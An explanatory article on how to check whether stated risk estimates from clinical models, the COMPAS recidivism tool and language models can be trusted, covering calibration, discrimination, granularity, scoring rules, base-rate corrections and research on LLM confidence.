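# Checking whether a machine's stated risk estimates can be trusted

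## What a stated probability claims

A stated probability is the number that a person or a system gives for the chance of an event. Weather services, insurers and doctors have long used such numbers, and many now come from software, such as clinical calculators, machine-learning models, and language models asked how sure they are. A single outcome can't show whether an estimate of 12% was accurate, because the event either happens or does not. Checking such estimates takes many cases, and it helps to know beforehand what a person or system claims by giving one.

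Suppose a web calculator shows a patient "your risk is 12.37%". A patient who takes this at face value accepts four claims: somebody has defined the event, roughly 12 in 100 people who see this figure will have it, a neighbour with 11% really has a slightly lower risk, and the digits after the decimal point are meaningful.

It is easy to overlook how the predicted event is defined. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, show the output of CRASH, a calculator for patients with traumatic brain injury, for an imaginary 54-year-old with a 59% risk of an "unfavourable outcome". That outcome is death or severe disability within six months, so a family that takes 59% as the chance of dying has misunderstood it. Even for a rain forecast, someone has to decide how much rain still counts as none, and over what area, as Höltgen (2026)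 points out in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*.

### Four properties that can fail separately

Stated probabilities are **calibrated** when they match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the cases given 20% happen. Statisticians plot this comparison in a reliability diagram or summarize it in one number, the expected calibration error. Höltgen shows why calibration matters with the example of a person for whom getting wet without an umbrella is three times as bad as carrying one on a dry day. If the forecasts are calibrated, no threshold for taking the umbrella does better over the year than a 25% chance of rain, and the person can work out in advance how much annoyance to expect.

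But calibration is easy to achieve. Suppose 340 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have the event. The **base rate**, the share of all cases in which the event happens, is then 34%. A program that states a 34% risk for every patient is perfectly calibrated on these patients. It is also useless for deciding whom to treat, because every patient would get the same advice.

The 34% program lacks **discrimination**, the ability to separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event was given a higher number than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a program with no discrimination, like this one, scores 0.5.

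Suppose instead that, of ten patients, the three who will have the event get estimates of 6% and the other seven get 1%. All three rank above the other seven, so the AUROC is 1. But the estimates add up to only 0.25 expected events, and three happened. Such estimates are mis-scaled, meaning that they rank cases usefully but are wrong as probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but doctors who followed the resulting numbers would advise even a woman at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

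This happens in practice, in milder form. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a comparison of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on two million patients. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2-2011 had one of 0.771, so they ranked patients about equally well, with Framingham slightly ahead. But at the customary 20% threshold, QRISK2 selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and Framingham selected 206, because a Framingham "20%" corresponded to a lower real event rate. Most developers nevertheless report ranking. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, appraisals of machine-learning models across medicine have repeatedly found that calibration is the performance measure studies most often omit.

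**Granularity** is how finely a system divides its estimates, measured by the distinct values it actually uses. Suppose a system outputs only 5% and 40%, and both match the observed outcomes. A finer test would split the people at 5% into half at 1% and half at 9%. A doctor who orders a scan at 8% or above would scan no one in this group, including the half whose risk is 9%. Coarse outputs also reduce discrimination slightly, but the AUROC can stay high, so it may not reveal the problem.

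**Reported precision** is the number of digits shown. (Machine-learning papers also use "precision" for the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct.) For example, a system might sort people into three groups and print a risk of 4.9817%, 12.3704% or 30.0291%, with the outcomes in each group matching its figure. The decimals don't help tell people apart, because nobody ever gets a nearby figure such as 12.3698%. And if the middle figure is based on 400 past patients, chance variation in the sample alone would typically move it by about 1.6 percentage points, enough to turn 12 into 11 or 14.

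Real models can be much less stable than that. Riley and colleagues built the same kind of model for death within 30 days of a heart attack twice, once on 40,830 patients and once on a random 500 of them. For one person, the small model gave a risk of 0.24 with a 95% uncertainty interval from about 0.08 to 0.58, so even the first digit is in doubt. The estimate can also depend on the modelling technique. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) fitted five types of model to the same six facts about 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis. The AUCs all lay between 0.81 and 0.84, but the models gave one patient risks of 0.00, 0.011, 0.012, 0.028 and 0.10, in a setting where doctors act on risks of 0.02 or more. The two extreme values came from the two clearly miscalibrated models, which explains part of the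 spread but not the gap between 0.012 and 0.028.

### Scoring a set of probabilities, and a scale for small ones

The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For example, a model gives four patients risks of 80%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and only the first patient has the event. The differences are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, their squares are 0.04, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, and the average is 0.0625. Giving all four patients the base rate of 25% would score 0.1875.

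It is always worth computing the Brier score of a forecast that states the base rate *p* for every case. That score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half the cases have the event and only 0.0099 when one in a hundred does. A vendor who advertises a Brier score of 0.01 for a rare disease may therefore have a model that does no better than the base rate. The score also combines calibration and discrimination, so a bad score doesn't show which of the two is poor.

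Why square the differences, when a plain average would be easier to explain? Because the plain average rewards dishonesty. Let the chance of an event be 30%. A forecaster who says so has an expected absolute error of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and one who says 0% gets away with 0.30. Squared, the honest answer costs 0.21 and the 0% answer still costs 0.30. In general, for a chance *p* and a stated value *q*, the expected squared error is

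(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the distribution from which the outcome really comes, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. So is the log loss, which the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) list beside it: the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. The absolute error is not proper. A hospital that ranked suppliers by it would favour systems that push everything under 50% down to zero.

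Squared error barely penalizes large relative errors when the risk is small. If the true risk is 0.1% and a system states 1%, the tenfold overstatement adds only 0.000081 to the expected penalty. **Log-odds** make such differences visible. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
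|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |

A drop from 10% to 1% is ten times as large as a drop from 1% to 0.1% in percentage points, but the two are nearly equal in log-odds (2.40 and 2.31). Log-odds are the more sensible scale for comparing the risks of two vaccines or two reactor designs.

### Where the numbers come from

Statistical models fitted to outcomes often work on the log-odds scale without their users noticing. In logistic regression, the software multiplies each characteristic, such as age or a blood test result, by a weight, adds up the products to get a log-odds, and converts that into a probability. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the recorded outcomes most likely. Other techniques produce probabilities differently. Among other models, Yusufujiang and colleagues tried a random forest, which is a collection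 of decision trees that each make a prediction. If 400 of 500 trees predict thrombosis, the probability is 80%, and with 500 trees it can change only in steps of 0.2 percentage points. They also tried a support vector machine, which needs a second regression to convert its raw outputs into probabilities.

A points table assigns points for factors such as age and smoking, and lists a risk for each total. People often make one by rounding the weights of a fitted model, so that a nurse can add up the points on paper. The table cannot show more distinct risks than it has totals. The simplest kind is a look-up table with one line per group. Höltgen writes that the actress Angelina Jolie's doctors presumably got the 87% risk of breast cancer they gave her from such a table, based on data on women with the same genetic mutation.

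Language models can give probabilities in two ways, which people often confuse. The first is the token probability. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If a user asks whether a borrower will default, yes or no, the user can read the probability the model computed for "yes", provided the supplier gives access to it. The second is verbalized confidence, a number that the model writes as part of its answer, such as "I am 95% confident".

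A model's written confidence need not match its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of several models, found mean written confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above mean token-probability confidence on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above the share of correct answers. At least one of the models, Gemma-3-4B, was small and answered only 16% of the questions correctly, so the size of the gap may not carry over to stronger systems. Token probabilities are also not always the better calibrated measure. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which models trained on human feedback were better calibrated in their written confidence than in their token probabilities, though still overconfident.

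Written confidence is also coarse. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 and got between 15 and 28 distinct values from each, mostly round ones, a pattern called rounding bias. The numbers still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88. When a model writes "95%", it has also given some probability to other digits in place of the 9 and the 5. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) averages over those alternatives, which turned at most 12 distinct values into at least 630.

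The written number in particular is open to doubt. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence, which is not the same as learning how often they are right. This position paper favours a rival kind of model, so it is not neutral, but the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports experimental results that support its argument.

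### What "real uncertainty" can mean

It is not obvious what it would mean for 12.37% to reflect the real uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three concepts of probability, and each suggests a different answer.

A stated probability can be read in three ways. On the physical reading, it describes the world, which in practice means how often the event happens in the long run in cases like this one. On the second reading, it describes an agent's degree of confidence. Whether a language model has anything that deserves to be called confidence is an open question, but researchers can measure its internal states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that simple classifiers trained on these states told right answers from wrong with AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8, on the same questions where the model's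 written confidence did little better than chance. A written "95%" can therefore poorly reflect the model's internal state, whether or not it is a good guide to the world. On the third reading, the number describes how strongly the available information supports the conclusion, whatever anyone believes.

The checks most directly test what a stated probability claims about outcomes, because anyone with records can count them. Nobody can count evidential support, and examining a machine's internal states requires access that most users do not have.

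Interpreting a probability as a frequency has its own difficulty, because "cases like this one" can be defined in more than one way. Jolie could be grouped with women who had her mutation, or with women of her age and family history, and each grouping could have produced a different percentage. Höltgen accepts this. On his account, the 87% was her risk, but only relative to a method of describing and predicting, and there was no truer number. Philosophers who believe in physical chances would disagree. The dispute matters less for checking predictions than it seems to, because a single prediction of 12.37% is compatible with the event happening or not happening, so both sides have to judge the method on many cases.

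Past agreement between stated risks and outcomes is then decent evidence about the future. A bound derived by Höltgen implies that if a system overstates risk by 20 percentage points on average across a large population, fewer than 0.4% of all possible samples of 500 cases would show an average error below 5 points. This guarantee covers only cases drawn from the same population, so it does not extend to next year's patients or another hospital's.

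### The order of the checks

The first step is to establish what event the number refers to, because outcomes can't confirm a risk whose event is undefined. The second is to count the distinct values in use and, if the risks are in a table, to look for rounding or sparsely filled cells that hide real differences or create false ones. These two steps take little effort and catch many problems before anyone has to collect outcomes. The third step is to compare the stated risks with outcomes and make any correction needed. The number of digits is worth checking only after that, because a decimal place can't be more reliable than the whole number before it. The last step is to decide how to show the risk to users, which depends on how many digits remain.

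## Finding out what the number measures

A buyer can find out what a number measures before collecting any outcomes, mostly by asking the developer. The questions are whether the number is a probability, which event it refers to, over what period, for which people and in what unit.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American criminal justice agencies use to rate offenders from 1 to 10. It gives each person separate scores for reoffending, for violence and for failing to appear in court. In *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010) followed people whom Broward County in Florida had released from jail before trial. Each column below covers one event and uses the score meant for it.

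| COMPAS score | Any rearrest, 1 month | Any rearrest, 12 months | Violent rearrest, 12 months | Missed court, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 12.4% | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 27.5% | 2.6%* | 16.7% |
| 7 | 9.1% | 45.1% | 7.7% | 21.4% |
| 8 | 12.2% | 58.4% | 11.1% | 19.3% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 61.6% | 11.1%* | 14.3%* |

An asterisk marks a rate based on fewer than ten cases. A score of 8 corresponded to a rate of 11%, 12%, 19% or 58%, depending on the event and the period, but never to 80%.

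These are the questions to put to a developer, with the kind of answer to hope for and the kind to worry about.

| Question | Usable answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which event, and who records it? | Rearrest for any offence, from county arrest records | "Risk of reoffending" |
| Within what period, counted from when? | Twelve months from release | "Future risk" |
| On which people did you test it? | Defendants released before trial in this county | "Thousands of cases nationwide" |
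| In what unit? | The percentage of such people who have the event | "1 to 10, higher is riskier" |
| Is it a probability, and how do you know? | Yes, and here are the observed rates at each level | "The AUC is 0.85" |
| Was the event as common in the training data as in real life? | No, but we corrected the output to a base rate of 2% | "We balanced the classes to improve accuracy" |
| If a language model produced it, with what prompt? | The full prompt and answer format, identical to those in use | "The model reports its confidence" |

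"The AUC is 0.85" is the most tempting of the bad answers, because it sounds like evidence, but it describes only the ranking.

Even a clearly named event needs checking. Police arrest some innocent people and miss some guilty ones, so a rearrest rate is not a crime rate. Some developers also combine events. Blomberg and colleagues describe a Virginia scale on which 62% of defendants with a score of seven either missed court or were arrested again. A judge concerned only with new arrests cannot get that rate from the combined figure. A tool may also be used on a population it was not tested on. Blomberg and colleagues found no earlier study that had tested COMPAS on defendants awaiting trial, although Broward was already using it for them.

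The news organisation ProPublica later obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward in 2013 and 2014. Of those COMPAS marked as likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again within two years, counting offences as minor as driving with an expired licence. Of those it marked as likely to commit a violent crime, 20% did.

ProPublica made a mistake with its follow-up period, which is easy to do. Its records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody screened after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. As *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) explains, ProPublica dropped people screened after that date from its two-year data if they had not reoffended but kept many who had, which inflated the two-year reoffending rates. The 61% is therefore probably somewhat too high.

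### A rank read as a probability

A COMPAS score ranks an offender against a comparison group of offenders, called the norm group. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that Northpointe, the tool's developer, sorts the norm group's raw scores from lowest to highest and divides them into ten equal parts, or deciles. A new offender's score is the number of the decile his raw score falls into. An 8 therefore means that about 70% of the norm group looked less risky than he does and about 20% looked riskier.

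This step does not use data on later arrests. If every offender in the country became half as likely to reoffend, each decile would still hold a tenth of the norm group, and the same man would still get an 8.

The deciles also cover unequal ranges of raw scores. On the general recidivism scale, raw scores in the norm group ran from −2.84 to 1.87. The first decile covers scores up to −1.30, while the eighth covers only those from 0.20 to 0.40. Two people who both score 1 can therefore be much further apart in raw score than someone who scores 7 and someone who scores 8.

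A rank also depends on the people in the comparison. COMPAS offers eight norm groups: prison and parole, jail, probation and a composite, each for men and for women. The agency that buys the tool chooses among them. According to the guide, deciles make sense only "in a relative sense", and a low decile in a very violent norm group would not necessarily mean a low risk of violence.

A change of norm group can move a person from one decile to another when nothing about the person has changed. Agencies face this problem in practice. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report on about 21,000 Wisconsin assessments, examines which group the state should compare its offenders with in future.

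The deciles did not split Broward's defendants into equal tenths. *Predicting Crime*, an analysis of the county's data, reports that 1,440 of 7,214 defendants scored 1 and only 383 scored 10. A defendant with an 8 outranked 81% of the others in the county, not the 70% that the definition suggests.

The way COMPAS displays its results makes it more likely, and more understandable, that a probation officer will mistake a score for a probability. Northpointe's sample report, *COMPAS Risk Assessment*, shows scores as bars on a scale from 1 to 10. The risk bars are labelled "Low", "Medium" and "High", but the bars for needs such as substance abuse are labelled "Unlikely", "Probable" and "Highly Probable". Under the guide's cut-offs, a substance abuse score of 5 or more counts as "Highly Probable", and roughly six in ten people in the norm group score that high.

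The recidivism scores rank people fairly well. DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, studied 16,303 probationers and found that the rate of rearrest rose with each decile. In Broward it rose in 51 of 54 comparisons between neighbouring scores. The scores for missing court did much worse there, and the rate of missed court dates failed to rise in 23 of 50 comparisons. Blomberg and colleagues attribute this to small numbers and call this scale valid too, which seems generous.

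A county that wants probabilities from such a tool needs to build a table like the one from Broward, using its own records and stating the event and period. It can then print "58% rearrested within 12 months" beside a score of 8.

### A scale shifted by rebalanced training data

When developers rebalance a model's training data, the model still computes probabilities, but they refer to a population that doesn't exist.

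If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time, and some training methods tend to produce such a model. To avoid this, developers discard healthy patients from the training data until both groups are the same size, so the model learns from a population in which half the people are ill.

Suppose a hospital has records of 100,000 patients, 2,000 of them ill. The developer makes a balanced set by keeping all the ill patients and drawing 2,000 at random from the 98,000 healthy ones, which is one in 49. The model gives 500 patients in this set a risk of 80%, which is accurate for the set because 400 of them are ill and 100 are healthy. But each of those healthy patients represents 49 in the hospital's records. Across all the records, the model would give a risk of 80% to 400 ill patients and about 4,900 healthy ones, so only about 7.5% of the patients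 given that risk would be ill.

The general correction is

corrected odds = stated odds × true base odds ÷ training base odds,

where the base odds are the odds that correspond to the base rate. In the example, the true base odds are 2 to 98, or 1/49, and the training base odds are 1. So the user divides each stated odds by 49.

| Stated probability | Stated odds | Corrected odds | Corrected probability |
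|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.0051 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.0204 | 2.0% |
| 80% | 4 | 0.0816 | 7.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 0.388 | 27.9% |
| 98% | 49 | 1 | 50% |

A patient with a stated risk of 50% is only as likely to be ill as the average patient, and one with a stated risk of 98% has an even chance of being ill.

The formula follows from Bayes' theorem. The odds that a patient is ill, given his data, equal the base odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common such data are among ill people than among healthy people. Discarding healthy patients at random doesn't change what healthy patients look like, so the likelihood ratio stays the same and only the base odds change. Dividing the model's odds by the training base odds and multiplying by the true base odds corrects for this change. The correction subtracts 3.89 from every patient's log-odds. The order of the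 patients stays the same, and so does the AUROC, so a developer who tests only the ranking won't notice the problem.

The same correction applies if the developer kept all the healthy patients but counted each ill one 49 times. It is no longer exact if the developer selected healthy patients by some criterion, such as having complete test results, or added artificial ill patients, because either can change the likelihood ratio. A hospital where 5% of patients are ill can use 5/95 in the formula instead of 2/98, provided that its ill patients resemble the ill patients in the training data and its healthy patients resemble the healthy ones. The formula can't fix a model that was wrong on its own training population; that requires a correction fitted to outcomes.

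Anyone who knows the base rate can check for this mistake without knowing individual patients' outcomes. Over a large group of ordinary patients, the stated risks should average roughly the base rate. If 2% of patients have the disease and the model's average estimate is 30%, rebalancing is the first thing to ask about. It is best to ask before correcting the estimates, because the developer may have already corrected them, and applying the formula a second time would turn 7.5% into 0.17%.

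### Confidence in an answer read as the chance of an event

Suppose a bank asks a language model whether each of three borrowers will default, and how confident it is. The model answers "yes, 60%", "no, 70%" and "no, 95%". Each percentage is the model's confidence in its yes or no, so its estimated chances of default are 60%, 30% and 5%. If the bank's software stores only the percentages and treats them as chances of default, it will rank the safest borrower as the riskiest.

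Subtracting the model's confidence in one answer from 100% gives its estimate for the other only when there are two possible answers. If the model names pneumonia as the diagnosis with 70% confidence, the remaining 30% covers every other disease and the possibility of no disease, and there is no way to tell how much of it belongs to heart failure.

"Confidence" can also mean how sure someone is of an answer, which subtraction can't convert into a risk. A cardiologist who knows that a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack is 30% can be completely confident in the answer "probably not". In "I am 95% confident that the risk is about 10%", the risk is about 10%, and the 95% describes how sure the speaker is of that estimate. A prompt that asks for the chance of the event itself over a stated period avoids most of this ambiguity.

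### How a language model produces its two numbers

A well-worded question still leaves the choice between token probability and verbalized confidence, and a model computes these at different moments.

To read a token probability, the user needs a prompt that ends just where the answer should begin. For a yes-or-no question, the usual method takes only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and rescales them to add up to 1. This can hide how little probability the model gave to those two answers. If the model gives "yes" 1%, "no" 2% and all other text 97%, the rescaled probability of "yes" is 33%.

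Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens penalizes longer answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. The geometric mean is convenient for comparing answers, but it isn't the probability of any event. The product is a probability, but only of one particular wording. A model may put all its probability on one country and still split it between "UK" and "United Kingdom".

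Verbalized confidence comes after the answer, which is by then part of the text the model is processing. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) elicited it in a separate step by showing each model the question, the options and its own answer, and having it choose one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Both numbers helped to predict whether the model would decline to answer when allowed to, and each captured only part of the relevant information in the model's internal state.

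Either number may have little to do with how often an event happens. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest clinical example. The researchers wanted to estimate the pre-test probability of a disease, the chance that a patient has it before the doctor orders the test. They turned the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients into sentences and gave these to two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B. Doctors had reviewed the charts to establish who had sepsis (43% of the patients), arrhythmia (16%) and congestive heart failure (11%).

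To get the token probability, Gao and colleagues asked the model whether the patient had the disease, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. The results always lay between 0.323 and 0.337, so they barely differed between patients. As pre-test probabilities, they would be about ten percentage points too low for sepsis and three times too high for heart failure. To get the verbalized probability, they asked the model how likely the disease was. The average AUROC was 0.499 for token probabilities and 0.509 for verbalized ones, so both ranked patients about as well as chance.

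A conventional classifier trained on the same records did better for all three diseases. That comparison is a little unfair, because the classifier had learned from outcomes and the language models had not. But Gao and colleagues also trained a classifier on the language models' internal representations of the patients, and for sepsis it did nearly as well as the conventional one. Those representations evidently contained useful information that was missing from both of the models' stated numbers. Both models are now old, and stronger ones may do better.

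*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) compared GPT-4 with 553 clinicians on five cases. GPT-4 did somewhat better, though its estimates could still be far off. For a pneumonia case with a reference probability of 25–42% before testing, its median estimate was 72% and the clinicians' was 80%. It overestimated the probability as the clinicians did, as one would expect of a model that has learned from what people write. In all five cases, its average error before testing was smaller than the clinicians', partly because its answers varied less.

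### What changes when the prompt changes

The token probability of an answer can vary widely with how one asks for it, which makes it less useful as a measure of confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations of model and question set with 734 to 1,155 questions each. They kept every answer, its verbalized confidence and its grade fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when they read its token probability.

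The token score (the geometric mean described above) averaged 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question. The same answers averaged 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The average score was below the share of correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question, and above it in all 20 with the original prompt. So the same model can look underconfident or overconfident about the same answers, depending on the prompt.

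The order of the answers changed too, and the token score's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Verbalized confidence scored 0.702 in both settings, so on average it was better than the token score in the first and worse in the second. This may explain why earlier researchers disagreed about which is better.

Most of the change came from the instruction. When Kim and Kang moved the word "Answer:" from the end of the question to the start of the reply, verbalized confidence's lead in AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.134 to 0.153. When they replaced the plain question with a request for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, verbalized confidence fell behind by 0.019.

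Verbalized confidence also had weaknesses. Kim and Kang supplied answers and asked the models to rate them. The models gave a correct answer in its standard form 0.114 more confidence than an equally correct answer in another accepted form. They gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one on average, and in 22% of pairs they gave the correct answer less.

The experiments used short English questions and mostly small models, though the prompt also had an effect in models with up to 72 billion parameters. They did not include closed models or models that reason before answering. The effect was much smaller when the models chose among lettered options, where the AUROC shifted by 0.043 on average and the same score always remained the better of the two. A supplier who needs a stable number would do well to restrict answers to lettered options.

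The format of the rating matters at least as much. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models about their confidence in three ways: as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two points, and a pass scored zero.

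If the three formats measured the same thing, they would put the questions in a similar order. Ghosh and colleagues decided in advance to require rank correlations of at least 0.60, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. They found correlations of 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and passing, and 0.247 between labels and passing.

Part of the reason is that the numbers hardly varied. Of 15,000 replies, 13,121 stated 90 or more, which leaves little variation to correlate. But this bunching doesn't explain why the models' choices contradicted their numbers. With those points, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. A model that was really 90% sure would therefore never pass, yet the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they stated 90 or more. All five models belong to one family,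 and none has more than 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for other models.

In both cases, the supplier should report the full prompt, the answer format and how token probabilities are combined into the confidence score. It should also have tested the score under the prompt that customers will use. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted under one prompt doesn't carry over to another, so a routine change to a prompt's wording can invalidate a threshold set months earlier.

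### Confidence that follows commitment

Verbalized confidence depends heavily on how one asks for it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that it measures how ready a model is to stand by its answer. Kumaran had each of eight models answer questions and rate its confidence, without mentioning what came next. A later prompt showed the model its answer again and let it choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know".

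Kumaran computed two AUROCs from the same ratings. The first measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, and the second measures how well they separate answers the model later gave from those it withheld. The second was higher by 0.16 on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. When token probabilities were used instead of ratings, the average difference was only 0.015 in the four models that answer without reasoning first.

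Such a gap could arise even if a model's confidence is a genuine but noisy estimate of being right. If the model withholds every answer whose confidence falls below some cut-off, its confidence will predict the decision almost perfectly. Kumaran tested this explanation by removing from verbalized confidence everything that token probability could account for, since token probability was the better guide to correctness in these models. If the explanation were right, only noise should have remained. The remainder still predicted the decision to withhold (median AUROC 0.64) but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). The argument depends on token probability being a good stand-in for the evidence behind an answer, which is plausible for multiple-choice questions but hard to prove.

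Kumaran also examined the internal states of two of the models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. A simple classifier used Gemma 4's internal state just after an answer to predict whether the model would later withhold that answer. It achieved an AUROC of 0.94, although the prompt offering the choice had not yet appeared. The same method predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The later decision was also far easier to predict than correctness in Gemma 3. When Kumaran shifted Gemma 4's internal state in a direction associated with low verbalized confidence, the model withheld more answers.

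In the four models that reason before answering, verbalized confidence again predicted the decision better than correctness, in 15 of 16 combinations, but it also separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them. Verbalized confidence therefore contains some information about whether an answer is right, and for some models it may be the best number available. These are one researcher's experiments, and the related work by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues comes from the same laboratory, Google DeepMind, so it would be rash to rely on them heavily. Still, a user who sees "95% confident" has reason to consider that the model might stand by a wrong answer just as firmly.

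### When a good ranking is enough

Suppliers can fairly reply that a number that isn't a probability can still rank cases usefully, as the COMPAS recidivism scores do, and that a correction fitted to outcomes can supply the probabilities later. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* uses token probabilities to address models that express high confidence whether or not they are right. In Kim and Kang's experiments, the AUROC under the original prompt was 0.757, which is good enough for deciding which answers a human should check first.

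The reply works if the supplier has tested the ranking on the event the customer cares about, with the prompt the customer will use. It doesn't work as a general defence, because changing the prompt or the format changed the order of the cases as well as the scale. A good ranking of trivia answers is also not evidence of a good ranking of patients, and Gao and colleagues found no useful ranking of patients.

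Even when verbalized confidence is somewhat useful for ranking answers by how likely they are to be right, other numbers may rank them better. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with the agreement among ten answers to the same question, using 842 questions of which the models got 28% right. After both measures were adjusted to fit outcomes, verbalized confidence had a Brier score of 0.171 and agreement had one of 0.147, where lower is better. Stating 28% every time would have scored 0.202. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better than verbalized confidence did, but it took about ten times as much computation.

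Whether a ranking is enough also depends on the decision. A clinic with ten open appointments can give them to the ten highest-ranked patients without knowing their probabilities. But if it promises an appointment to everyone whose risk is above 8%, it has to know which score corresponds to an 8% risk.

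## Counting the values the system really uses

A clinic that promises an appointment to everyone above an 8% risk needs a system that can distinguish a 7% risk from a 9% risk. Many systems can't, because they only state a handful of values, such as 5% and 10%. Anyone who can run the system can count the values it uses without collecting any data on outcomes.

### Four counts from a few hundred outputs

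The buyer runs the system on 300 to 500 real cases, with the prompt, answer format and settings that users will have. A value that the system gives in 1% of cases has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 outputs, so a sample of this size finds nearly all the values used at least that often. The cases should vary as much as those in real use, since a system that gives the same risk to 300 nearly identical patients may be right to do so. It is best to save the raw outputs, because display software may round them or add decimals.

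Suppose a bank asks a language model for the chance that each of 400 applicants will default, and gets these answers:

| Stated risk | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 4 | 16 | 120 | 100 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 24 | 4 | 8 |

The model uses ten distinct values, so a threshold can divide the applicants into a safer and a riskier group in only nine ways. The count also slightly overstates how finely the model distinguishes between applicants, because a value that four people received counts as much as one that 120 received.

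The share of applicants given one of the three most common values corrects for that. Here, 300 of the 400 applicants, or 75%, get an estimate of 5%, 10% or 20%. When the share is high, a small change in the threshold can change the decision for many people at once. If the bank had been approving only applicants below 10% and now includes those at 10%, it approves another 100 people, a quarter of the total.

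Multiples of five make up 376 of the 400 answers, or 94%. Only 21 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 are multiples of five, so a system that didn't favor round numbers would give them about a fifth of the time. A share far above that indicates rounding bias. For rare events, such as when all the risks are below 4%, it makes more sense to look for a preference for whole or half percentages instead.

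The last count is the entropy, which measures how evenly the outputs spread over the values. If *p*ᵢ is the share of outputs that have the *i*-th value, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Entropy is 0 for a system that always gives the same answer. For a system that uses *n* values equally often, it is log₂ *n*, or 6.66 bits for 101 values. The bank's answers have an entropy of 2.56 bits. Since 2 to the power of 2.56 is about 5.9, they are about as varied as those of a system that uses six values equally often. Six therefore describes this model better than ten.

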